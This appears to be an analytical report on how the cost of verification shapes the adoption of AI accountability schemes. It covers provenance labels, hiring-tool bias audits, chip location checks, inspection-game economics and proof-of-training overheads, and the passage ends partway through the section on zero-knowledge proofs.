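# How verification cost shapes which AI accountability schemes get adopted

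## What is checked, who checks it and who pays

An AI accountability scheme is a way for an outsider to check a claim about an AI system, its output, its training or its hardware. The outsider may be a regulator, a customer, a foreign government or a person looking at a picture on a phone. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out an early and broad version of the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They observed that AI companies were publishing ethics principles, but that outsiders often could not tell whether the companies kept to them. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", statements that evidence could support or refute. They sorted the means of checking into institutions (outside auditors, for example), software (logs of what a system did) and hardware (chips with security features). They also warned that verifiable claims would not be enough, because somebody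 would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Adoption since then has been uneven. Companies attach origin records to AI-made pictures in bulk, New York City requires bias audits that few employers seem to publish, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model remain mostly in research papers. Cost is the obvious explanation, since people run cheap checks and skip expensive ones, but there are others. The party that would have to pay may gain nothing from the check, the check may reveal secrets, or the scheme may not work. Choosing among these explanations requires being clear about what "cost" means, because the word can refer to several things.

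### Four kinds of claim

Claims such as *an AI system made this image* concern provenance, the recorded history of a media file. The main standard is Content Credentials, which an industry coalition called C2PA publishes. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the tool that makes or edits a file attaches a record of what it did and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, then signs both with a key that a certificate authority has vouched for. If the file is changed later, it no longer matches the fingerprint. People can strip the record off, so some tools also add a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself that a detector can find.

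Auditors can check the claim that a hiring tool passes a bias test. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex and by race, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

Proof of training is evidence that a developer trained a model with the stated procedure, data set or amount of computing. One method is recomputation, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and the verifier reruns the training between two of them to see whether it gives the reported result. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

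The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers move them to other countries. Location verification checks that an exported chip is where its owner says it is, such as in the approved country. It is one kind of compute verification, which covers where chips are and what they are computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, attestations by companies, or "pings", in which the chip signals its location.

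### Prover, verifier and soundness

All four cases involve a prover and a verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security. The prover, whether a developer, platform, employer or chip owner, is the party whose claim is in question, and the verifier checks that claim. The arrangement has to work even if the prover is lying. The paper also separates verification from enforcement, since a verifier detects a false claim but someone else may have to punish it.

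A scheme is sound if a false claim is very unlikely to pass the check. An honest prover should also be able to pass. Soundness depends on the particular claim being checked. Forging a Content Credential would mean breaking current cryptography, so the scheme is close to sound for the claim "this signing tool produced this record". It doesn't support the claim "this picture has no credential, so no AI made it", because removing a credential takes no skill. Bias audits have a similar problem. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits under the New York law and found that missing demographic data could hide results that would look like discrimination, so an auditor can follow the rules exactly and still pass a biased tool.

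### The cost of checking

The cost of checking a claim is everything the prover and verifier spend to make it checkable and to check it. It has four parts, and a scheme's cost can be low in one part and prohibitively high in another.

Set-up costs arise once, before any check. C2PA charges no licence fee for its standard, but a company that wants a trusted signing certificate must have its product evaluated for conformance and security, then pay whatever the certificate authority charges.

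Prover overhead is the extra work, such as computing, that the prover does, expressed as a percentage or multiple of the original task. It is small for Content Credentials, typically a few kilobytes per file, but very large for zero-knowledge proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a one-day fine-tuning run would need almost three years of proving on the same hardware.

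A check can take the verifier little work even when it takes the prover a huge amount. Anyone can check the proofs that Xia and colleagues describe, and each check takes seconds or less. When a check needs human judgement, though, checking can take more work than producing the thing being checked. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes this as a problem of marginal cost, since one more AI output costs almost nothing to produce, while accountability generally requires someone to look at the particular case. Finding the evidence can also take a lot of time. The six researchers on Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the New York audits, because they knew of no public register and employers posted the documents wherever they liked.

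The last part is exposure, meaning the secrets or private data that a check reveals to the verifier. It is rarely billed, but it can decide whether a check happens at all. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the leading AI companies to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and much of their proposal covers how to grant this access without leaking confidential information. Baker and colleagues go further and treat confidentiality as a requirement for any international scheme.

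These parts trade off against one another. A zero-knowledge proof exposes almost nothing but requires extra computation from the prover. Plain recomputation spares the prover the cryptography, but the verifier needs the data and the model. Secure hardware that attests to its own computations is fast and protects secrets, but it requires trusting the chip's maker. Calling a scheme "too expensive" therefore leaves unclear which part is the problem and whether a different design would only shift the burden elsewhere.

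Sampling is the main way to bring the total down. The verifier checks a random fraction of cases, so that the total stays low even when each check is dear. If a prover has falsified a fraction *f* of all cases, and the verifier picks *n* at random and can always recognise a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of cases are false, 300 random checks give about a 95% chance of detection, whether the prover handled ten thousand cases or ten billion. Smaller frauds are harder to detect. If only one case in 10,000 is false, the same chance of detection takes about 30,000 checks. The prover must also be unable to alter the chosen cases afterwards. To prevent this, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the prover first commit to a fingerprint of the entire computation,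 then open only the few entries that the random draw selects.

Who bears these costs matters as much as their total, because a check that is cheap for society as a whole can still cost the party that runs it more than that party gains. Under the New York law, the employer is responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built the tool, although a vendor may commission one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar split among services that AI agents call on, where the operators must build the checks but others benefit. It notes that the same split slowed the spread of web encryption certificates and email authentication.

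### The cost of the result

None of this includes the cost of the result, which is what the prover loses because of what the check shows. The prover may lose users or sales, or have to pay fines.

The hiring law provides an example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues use these figures to explain the federal "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If a second employer's tool advances 50 men and 30 women from the same number of applicants, the ratio is 0.6. The auditor does the same work and charges the same fee, but the second employer has to post the lower ratio on its own website, where any rejected applicant's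 lawyer can read it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires no action on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply in full.

Halving the auditor's fee would do very little for the second employer. A zero-knowledge proof would not help either, because it would still reveal the result, which is what worries the employer. For the same reason, an employer's silence is hard to interpret. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided automated tools altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. They may have been put off by the price of an audit or by what it might show.

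### Five stages of adoption

"Adopted" is as slippery a word as "cost". A scheme can be at any of five stages:

1. Specified: someone has written down how the check would work.
2. Built: a working version exists, if only in a laboratory.
3. Promised or required: a company has committed itself to the check, or a law demands it.
4. Deployed: provers have put it into the products or procedures that the claim concerns.
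5. Run: verifiers carry out the check as a matter of routine, and someone acts on the result.

The order is logical and not always historical, since a legislature can require a check that nobody has yet built.

Schemes have stalled at every stage of development. In a 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and say that the upper two are not yet feasible. Those two levels exist only as specifications, as do many of the hardware methods in Baker and colleagues' survey. Proofs of training are one stage further along. The systems that Xia and colleagues list do run, but on research set-ups ranging from one processor core to four graphics processors, far short of the thousands of chips behind a leading model.

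Location verification is harder to classify because the parties disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while a congressman told reporters that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it. The law does not yet require it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, described the bill in mid-November as still being negotiated as part of the annual defence act.

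Hiring audits are required, but few are visible. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Even where audits exist, enforcement is in doubt. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective".

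Labels on AI-made images have progressed further than the other schemes, but they also fall short. Toolmakers have attached machine-readable signals to files billions of times, and the large platforms have promised to read them. Yet when a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, even the best platforms labelled only 67% of them. A survey that asked platforms whether they "support Content Credentials" would not have revealed this gap between deploying the signals and routinely checking them.

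### What would count as evidence of a threshold

If cost governs adoption, each party should have a cost threshold above which it stops running checks. The threshold depends on the party and the use, so one figure is unlikely to fit AI as a whole. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) makes this point about checks on AI services, where a high-stakes customer may accept an overhead that would make a fast consumer product unviable.

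The best evidence would come from comparing the number of checks under the same scheme at different prices, either before and after a price drop or between two places, while the law, the rewards and the consequences of the result stay the same. If the price falls and the number of checks doesn't change, cost was probably not the obstacle. The next best evidence would come from comparing two equally sound ways of checking the same claim, one more expensive than the other. Content Credentials and zero-knowledge proofs of training are too different for this comparison. Companies use the first, which adds kilobytes of data, and mostly don't use the second, which multiplies computation by 1,000, but the two also differ in what they check, who wants to know and what consequences the answer could have.

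AI offers very little of either kind. Perhaps the nearest thing to a price experiment began in June 2026, when the certificate seller SSL.com introduced a free tier of C2PA signing certificates, according to its *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, the company's head, Grove, argues that security standards succeed or fail on whether people can afford them. Grove has certificates to promote and gives no count of users before and after. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because other conditions were changing at about the same time. C2PA had recently made its conformance evaluation a condition of getting a trusted certificate, which raised one part of the set-up cost shortly before the free tier lowered another, and several governments were bringing in labelling rules.

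In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes across industries, including aviation and financial reporting, and found that public bodies were more involved where verification was costly. But information was also sensitive and potential harm high in those same places, and the researchers state explicitly that their cases do not establish cause.

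Prices are also hard to observe. Companies that admit outside assessors usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and a scheme that has never been put into practice has no price. Cheaper versions of a scheme also tend to be less sound. Often nobody can count the parties that declined to check. The New York law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide whether their own tools do. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or uses no such tool.

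## Economic models of when checking is worth its cost

Economists and game theorists were studying costly checks on borrowers, criminals and arms-control treaties long before anyone proposed checking AI systems. Their models give a formula for the cost above which checking is no longer worthwhile. This threshold is hard to find in data because, in the same models, a more expensive check is not necessarily used less often over a wide range of costs.

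### Checks as a threat

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contracts two people will sign when only one of them can see the outcome and the other must pay to learn it. Suppose a lender funds a small business in return for a tenth of its profit. Only the owner knows the profit, so the lender would have to inspect the books every year. A plain loan is cheaper to monitor because the owner owes a fixed sum, and as long as it arrives, the lender doesn't need to know the profit. The lender inspects only when the owner claims to be unable to pay. Townsend offered this as one explanation for why so much borrowing takes the form of simple debt. The possibility of inspection works mainly as a deterrent, since an owner has little reason to make a false claim that will bring an inspection.

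Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) starts from the offender instead. Becker's offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Raising a fine costs the state little and catching people costs it a lot, so a few checks with heavy penalties may deter as well as many checks with light ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to companies that hold personal data. A company complies if

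*k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*),

where *k* is the cost of complying, *ρ* the probability of detection, *F* the fine and *L* the loss of reputation. It treats detection as a stronger lever than the fine. The formula suggests one reason, which is that raising *ρ* by 10% raises the whole right-hand side by 10%, while raising *F* by 10% does nothing to *L*.

In both theories the verifier carries out the checks it has announced, but a real inspector may not. If the threat of checks has made every firm honest, the checks cost money and find nothing, so an inspector who is free to skip them will be tempted to. Firms that expect this will start breaking the rules.

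### The inspection game

The inspection game is the standard model of when checking is worth its cost. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), Cold War arms control motivated most of the early work on the game, and later researchers applied it to tax, customs and pollution.

A firm can comply or violate, and an inspector can check it or leave it alone. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Five quantities matter:

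- *g*, what the firm gains by violating
- *F*, what the firm loses if the inspector catches it
- *c*, what a check costs the inspector
- *d*, the probability that a check detects a violation
- *B*, what catching a violation is worth to the inspector

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the firm complies and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, the firm breaks the rules, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the inspector checks at random and the firm breaks the rules at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

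To find the check rate, look at the firm's choice. Let *q* be the probability of a check. A violation brings in *g* and costs *F* with probability *qd*, so the firm expects *g* − *qdF*. Compliance brings zero. The firm is indifferent between the two when

*g* − *qdF* = 0, which gives *q* = *g*/(*dF*).

The violation rate comes from the inspector's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the firm is violating. A check costs *c* and yields *B* with probability *pd*, so the inspector is indifferent when

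*pdB* − *c* = 0, which gives *p* = *c*/(*dB*).

Neither rate can exceed 1, and this is where the threshold comes from. If *c* is greater than *dB*, a check loses money even when the inspector is certain that the firm is violating. Nobody checks, and every firm violates. (On the firm's side, if *g* is greater than *dF*, violating pays even under constant inspection.)

Suppose a firm gains $50,000 by violating and loses $500,000 if the inspector catches it. A check costs $20,000, detects a violation 80% of the time and is worth $100,000 to the inspector when it does. The check rate is 50,000/(0.8 × 500,000), or 12.5%. The violation rate is 20,000/(0.8 × 100,000), or 25%. The inspector's cost threshold is 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000. Changing only the cost of a check gives this:

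| Cost of one check | Firms checked | Firms violating |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| $20,000 | 12.5% | 25% |
| $40,000 | 12.5% | 50% |
| $79,000 | 12.5% | 98.75% |
| Above $80,000 | 0% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the check rate in the middle column stays at 12.5% as the price of a check rises. The inspector may check less at first, but then more firms violate, and each check becomes more likely to find a violation. This leads the inspector to check more again, until the rate returns to 12.5%, the only rate at which firms are indifferent between complying and violating. The lasting effect of the higher price is a higher violation rate.

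Enforcement statistics would be misleading in such a world. Among 1,000 firms, the inspector makes 125 checks whether each costs $20,000 or $40,000. At the lower price, the checks catch 25 violators and miss 225. At the higher price, they catch 50 and miss 450. Someone who saw only the inspector's records would see twice as many catches at the higher price from the same number of checks, and might conclude that enforcement was better. Comparing the number of checks before and after a price cut is also hard to interpret, because an unchanged count could mean either that cost never mattered or that the lower cost led more firms to comply.

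Doubling the penalty *F* to $1 million halves the check rate to 6.25% but leaves violations at 25%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point about crime, and it is now called the paradox of penalties.

Suppose a new method halves the cost of a check to $10,000 but also halves the detection rate to 40%. Under the same formulas, the violation rate stays at 25% because it depends on *c* divided by *d*. The inspector has to check 25% of firms instead of 12.5%, so total spending stays the same, and the threshold drops to $40,000.

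### Where the game breaks down

Laboratory experiments support half of the paradox. According to the review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher punishments led participants playing inspectors to inspect less, as the theory predicts. But those playing offenders responded to the punishment more than equilibrium predicts. Real offenders seem to behave partly as Becker described, reacting to the size of the penalty without fully considering how it will affect how often inspectors inspect.

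Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, dropped the assumption that players calculate their best strategy. Their citizens and inspectors instead copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates cycle around the equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually wipes out one strategy, and high penalties do suppress crime. When inspectors are very few, the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below the rate at which inspection breaks even (*c*/*B* in the notation used here, since their inspectors never miss). If crime starts out rare, inspectors find nothing and give up, and crime takes over. This is worrying for a new accountability scheme launched while most firms still behave well, although the result assumes that inspectors learn only by imitation.

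Most regulators also can't buy as many checks as they would like. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and risks using them up too early. If the inspector in our example has $2.5 million a year to cover 1,000 firms, that buys exactly the 125 checks needed at $20,000 each. At $40,000 it buys only 62, and the expected penalty falls to about $25,000. Violating still brings in $50,000, so every firm does it. The fixed budget lowers the price above which deterrence fails from $80,000 a check to $20,000, even though each check would still be worth far more to the inspector than it costs.

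The inspector in the game also knows how many firms are violating, but a real inspector often learns this only by checking. If the true rate is 25% but the inspector believes it is 10%, a $20,000 check seems to be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $8,000. The inspector therefore doesn't check, and never finds the evidence that would correct the belief. A scheme can thus remain unused even at a price its verifier would be willing to pay if better informed.

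If bad publicity adds $500,000 to what a caught firm loses, the equilibrium has fewer checks and the same number of violations, as it does with higher fines. Publicity aimed at the inspector works better. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models journalists and other commentators who can investigate either AI developers or the regulators who are supposed to audit them. If exposure makes a missed violation embarrassing enough to double *B*, the violation rate in the worked example falls to 12.5% and the threshold rises to $160,000. But reputation is harder to fit into the inspection game than a fine, because the loss isn't a fixed sum. It depends on who hears of the result and on how many competitors have failed the same check. In many AI schemes the firm can also decline to be checked, which the game doesn't allow.

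### Checking a sample

The inspection game treats each firm as making one choice. Many provers make the same choice over and over, for example each time they label an image or answer a query, and repetition helps the verifier. The sampling formula given earlier can be turned round to show the prover's risk. With *f* now standing for the fraction of cases that the verifier checks, and *k* for the number of violations, the chance of catching at least one is

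1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With 5% of cases checked, a prover that cheats once has a 5% chance of being caught. One that cheats 14 times has about a 51% chance, and one that cheats 60 times about 95%. If each check detects only 80% of the violations it looks at, *f* becomes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of catching the prover that cheats 60 times falls to about 91%.

Sampling therefore works better against a long series of small violations than against a single large one, such as a forbidden training run. At an effective detection rate of 4%, a penalty has to be 25 times the gain to deter someone who needs to cheat only once. The formula also requires the checks to be independent. A prover is much less likely to be caught if it can guess which cases the verifier will check, or can put all its violations in one unchecked batch.

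*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same calculation to repeated audits. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. If the company never repairs a particular defect, the chance of catching it is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three. The paper concludes that regulators should improve detection or choose controls better, not hire more auditors. Its numbers don't fully support this, since perfect detection would raise the three-year figure to 0.784, while inspecting 16 controls instead of 8 would raise it to about 0.95. The conclusion depends on better detection being almost free, which the paper expects of automated checks.

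### When one party pays and another benefits

So far the inspector has both paid for the check and received its value. Suppose instead that an audit costs an employer $20,000 and saves it $5,000 in legal risk, while job applicants as a group gain $60,000 from fairer treatment. The total benefit is more than three times the price, but the employer won't buy the audit, even at $10,000, because it receives only $5,000 of that benefit. The audit happens only if the price falls below $5,000, if the applicants can find a way to pay, or if a law requires the employer to pay, as New York's hiring-audit law does.

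Public inspectors can have the same problem, because *B* is the value of a catch to the inspector, not to the public. If a detected violation spares the public $1 million of harm but earns the inspector's office credit worth only $100,000, the office stops checking once the cost reaches $80,000, while the public would want it to continue up to $800,000.

A legal obligation solves part of this problem, but the party that pays still has no reason to do more than the minimum. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this situation. An AI vendor chooses how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer buys only if auditability reaches a set floor, representing a procurement rule or a certificate. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, knowing that evidence of harm is of little use if switching vendors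 would be too expensive. A regulator punishes the vendor when there is evidence of harm.

The vendor does best by making the system exactly as auditable as the floor requires. Going further costs money and makes punishment more likely, without bringing extra sales. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance when the vendor also does less to reduce harm than is best for society. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. It falls only to 0.37 when customers are heavily locked in and there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch vendors lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero.

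In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor would stop at the floor even if auditability were free, because every further step raises its expected penalties. This result depends on customers who reward nothing above the floor, and a vendor that could win contracts by being more open might go well beyond it. Burnat and Davidson also say that their model has a single vendor, leaves out reputation built up over time and uses illustrative numbers. It treats independent audit capacity as given, without a price, so it can't show how much a regulator would buy.

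A further difficulty with Content Credentials and other signed records is that a signature is useless until somebody reads it. Suppose signing costs a news publisher $10,000 a year and would be worth $50,000 if every platform showed readers the signature. Suppose also that a platform would spend $1 million on reading signatures and gain $4 million if all content carried them. If these benefits grow in proportion to participation, the publisher will sign once platforms reaching 20% of its audience show signatures, and the platform will start reading them once 25% of content is signed. If nobody has started, neither side has a reason to go first, although both would be better off if everyone took part.

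Halving the cost of signing lowers the publisher's tipping point from 20% to 10%, but this doesn't help while the actual figure is zero. Economists call this a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a law can remove the bad equilibrium by setting a mandatory minimum standard. A large company that signs files or reads signatures for its own reasons can have a similar effect. But moving one side is enough only if the other side would gain by following. A platform that expects labels to drive users away will not read signatures, no matter how many files carry them.

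### Verification as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea of a threshold to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying it. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying depends on people and equals an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error but years for a bad investment.

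A firm automates a task when AI costs less than the human wage, but someone checks the output only when checking costs less than the "verification budget", the most anyone will pay for assurance. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that meet both conditions in the "safe industrial zone" and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in the "runaway risk zone". More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate without making them cheaper to verify, so unchecked work grows as a share of what AI does. The supply of checkers may even shrink, because experts learn by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

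The verification budget corresponds to *dB* in the inspection game, and Catalini and colleagues give reasons why it might change. Firms will spend more on checks if they are liable for harm or must insure against it. Without liability, a firm that skips the check keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that firms that neglect verification are "accumulating hidden risk". Having one AI system check another lowers the apparent cost, but if both tend to miss the same errors, the check is less reliable than it seems.

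The core model takes both wages and the verification budget as given, so it can't show how far either would adjust if checking became scarce. The claim that verification will stay scarce is also partly a matter of definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify checking as ordinary automated work once it becomes routine enough for a machine. The zero-knowledge proofs that Xia and colleagues measured don't fit this account because they take longer to produce than to check.

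As evidence, Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check quickly. This fits their argument, but these may also have been the things AI could do best at the time. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a prediction that would be easier to test. It argues that as AI agents make it cheaper to combine services from different suppliers, firms will buy more services from outside, but the increase will be smaller where the results are hard to verify. If the results are hard to verify only because nobody has built good evaluation tools, this difference should shrink as the tools improve.

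### Monitoring costs in models of AI regulation

Several recent papers derive thresholds for AI regulators or users. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a government, AI companies and users who shift over time towards whatever behaviour benefits them most. The government regulates only if the cost is lower than the benefit of regulating plus the loss it would suffer from not regulating. If companies produce true information and users adopt it, a further gain is added to that sum. Regulation takes hold in a simulation where the benefit is 6, the avoided loss 5 and the cost 9, and dies out in one where they are 2, 1 and 8.

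In Li and colleagues' model, unlike in the inspection game, cheaper enforcement leads to more enforcement, because the government is assumed to benefit from regulating whether or not it finds anyone breaking the rules. The inspector in the inspection game gains only by catching someone, and so has no reason to inspect when firms comply. Real regulators are probably somewhere in between, since an agency may get credit for being seen to inspect but still have to justify its budget with results.

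*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users as the verifiers. Users deal with a developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its system is safe. Some check every time, some check less once they trust the developer, and others never check. In one set of simulations, a safe system was worth 4 to a user. When checks cost little, developers settled on safe systems. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the population cycled as users checked less, developers turned to unsafe systems, and users started checking more again. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe systems, and users then stopped using AI.

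The penalty for unsafe systems in those simulations was 0.1, while safety cost the developer 0.5, so the fine alone could not have made developers choose safety. They probably did so because users who found a system unsafe stopped using it. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a good outcome needs both affordable checks and penalties larger than the cost of safety. The regulator is not a player in their model, and unsafe developers are penalized even if no user checks, so someone must be detecting violations at a cost the model leaves out.

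Both papers treat checking as a yes-or-no choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which concerns audits of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model, lets the auditor choose how intensively to check. More intensive audits detect more and cost more. When auditors have this choice, a higher price may lead to shallower audits rather than fewer, which a count of audits would not show. None of these papers estimates its quantities from real regulators or companies, so they show that a threshold can exist but not where it is.

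### Predictions that evidence can test

The models disagree about what a fall in the price of checking should do, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

1. If an inspector can choose freely how often to check, a price cut should reduce violations and leave the number of checks roughly where it was. If the inspector has a fixed budget, the number of checks should rise in proportion: half the price, twice the checks. Testing the first prediction requires an independent measure of violations, because the inspector's own catches can mislead.

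2. If price is above the threshold, checks should be almost absent and should start suddenly once the price falls far enough. A gradual increase would suggest that many parties with different thresholds are involved.

3. If the payer is not the one who benefits, moderate price cuts should achieve little. Moving the bill to the beneficiary, or making the check compulsory, should achieve much more. Compulsory checks should cluster at the legal minimum, with harm continuing behind paperwork that is in order.

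4. If signers are waiting for readers, cheaper signatures should attract few new signers, while an announcement by a large platform that it will read them should attract many at the old price.

5. If firms fear the cost of the result, those that expect to do badly should turn down even a free check, and those that expect to do well should pay for one and publish it. Firms should also object more to publication than to the fee.

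## Benchmarks of proofs of training

The published overhead of proofs of training ranges from saving a few files to doing hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as the training required. The method with the least overhead dates from 2021 and uses no advanced cryptography. Developers have not adopted it, for reasons largely unrelated to its overhead.

### Replaying training from saved checkpoints

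Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a form of recomputation. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a stolen model, and to check the work of outside computers that train part of a model for someone else. Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them and adjusts the model's weights slightly. Proof-of-learning relies on a record of these steps:

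1. Every *k* steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. The developer also logs the settings and the examples in each batch, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the examples to prevent a later swap.
2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. Random starting weights must fit the distribution that the developer claims to have used, and weights taken from an earlier model need a proof of their own.
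4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the *Q* largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the training data).
5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps on the same data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

When a verifier reruns the training steps between two checkpoints, the result rarely matches the developer's saved checkpoint exactly, even if the developer is honest. Graphics processors round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 gives 4. A processor doing thousands of additions at once may finish them in a different order each time. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a distance *δ* of the saved checkpoint. If *δ*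 is too small, honest developers fail, and if it is too large, dishonest ones can pass. The right value depends on the hardware, the model and the number of steps between checkpoints.

A verifier can save work by checking only the largest changes to the weights. Normal training changes the weights a little at a time, whereas someone who invents a training history for a stolen, finished model is likely to need a big jump somewhere.

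If an epoch has *S* steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and the verifier checks *Q* moves per epoch, then the verifier repeats a fraction *Qk*/*S* of the training. For example, with 1,000 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 100 steps and two moves checked per epoch, the verifier repeats 20% of the training. Over ten epochs, the developer stores 100 checkpoints, which take up 1.4 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. Developers commonly save checkpoints anyway, so the prover overhead is small.

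Proof-of-learning exposes much more, because the verifier needs both the weights and the training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the scheme's inventors, concluded that nobody could formally prove the scheme secure without first solving open problems in learning theory, and demonstrated two new attacks on it. A developer could therefore have rejected proof-of-learning even if it had been free.

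Two other papers tried to strengthen the replay approach. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. It also uses a model's temporary improvement on examples it has just seen to help a verifier test whether the claimed data went into the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) aims to remove the need for a tolerance. The developer trains at a higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and shares the rounding decisions, so an auditor with a different type of graphics processor can reproduce the run exactly. In both methods, the auditor still needs access to the data and enough computing power to repeat some or all of the training.

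### Why zero-knowledge proofs cost so much

A zero-knowledge proof can remove most of this exposure, along with the need to trust a tolerance, but it requires much more computing. Xia and colleagues attribute the extra computing to several causes.

One is the arithmetic. The prover has to rewrite the training step as equations over a finite field, a system of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at twelve. There is no rounding in a finite field, so the order of additions doesn't matter, and this makes powerful shortcuts possible. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

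*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If *C* is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, while redoing the work takes a trillion. The check fails with ordinary floating-point numbers because the two sides round differently even when *C* is right. Most provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which also needs exact arithmetic.

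AI chips are fast at AI because they have specialised circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The field elements used in proofs may have about 256 bits, and multiplying two of them takes several smaller operations on a slower part of the chip. Until very recently, provers did not use the specialised circuits.

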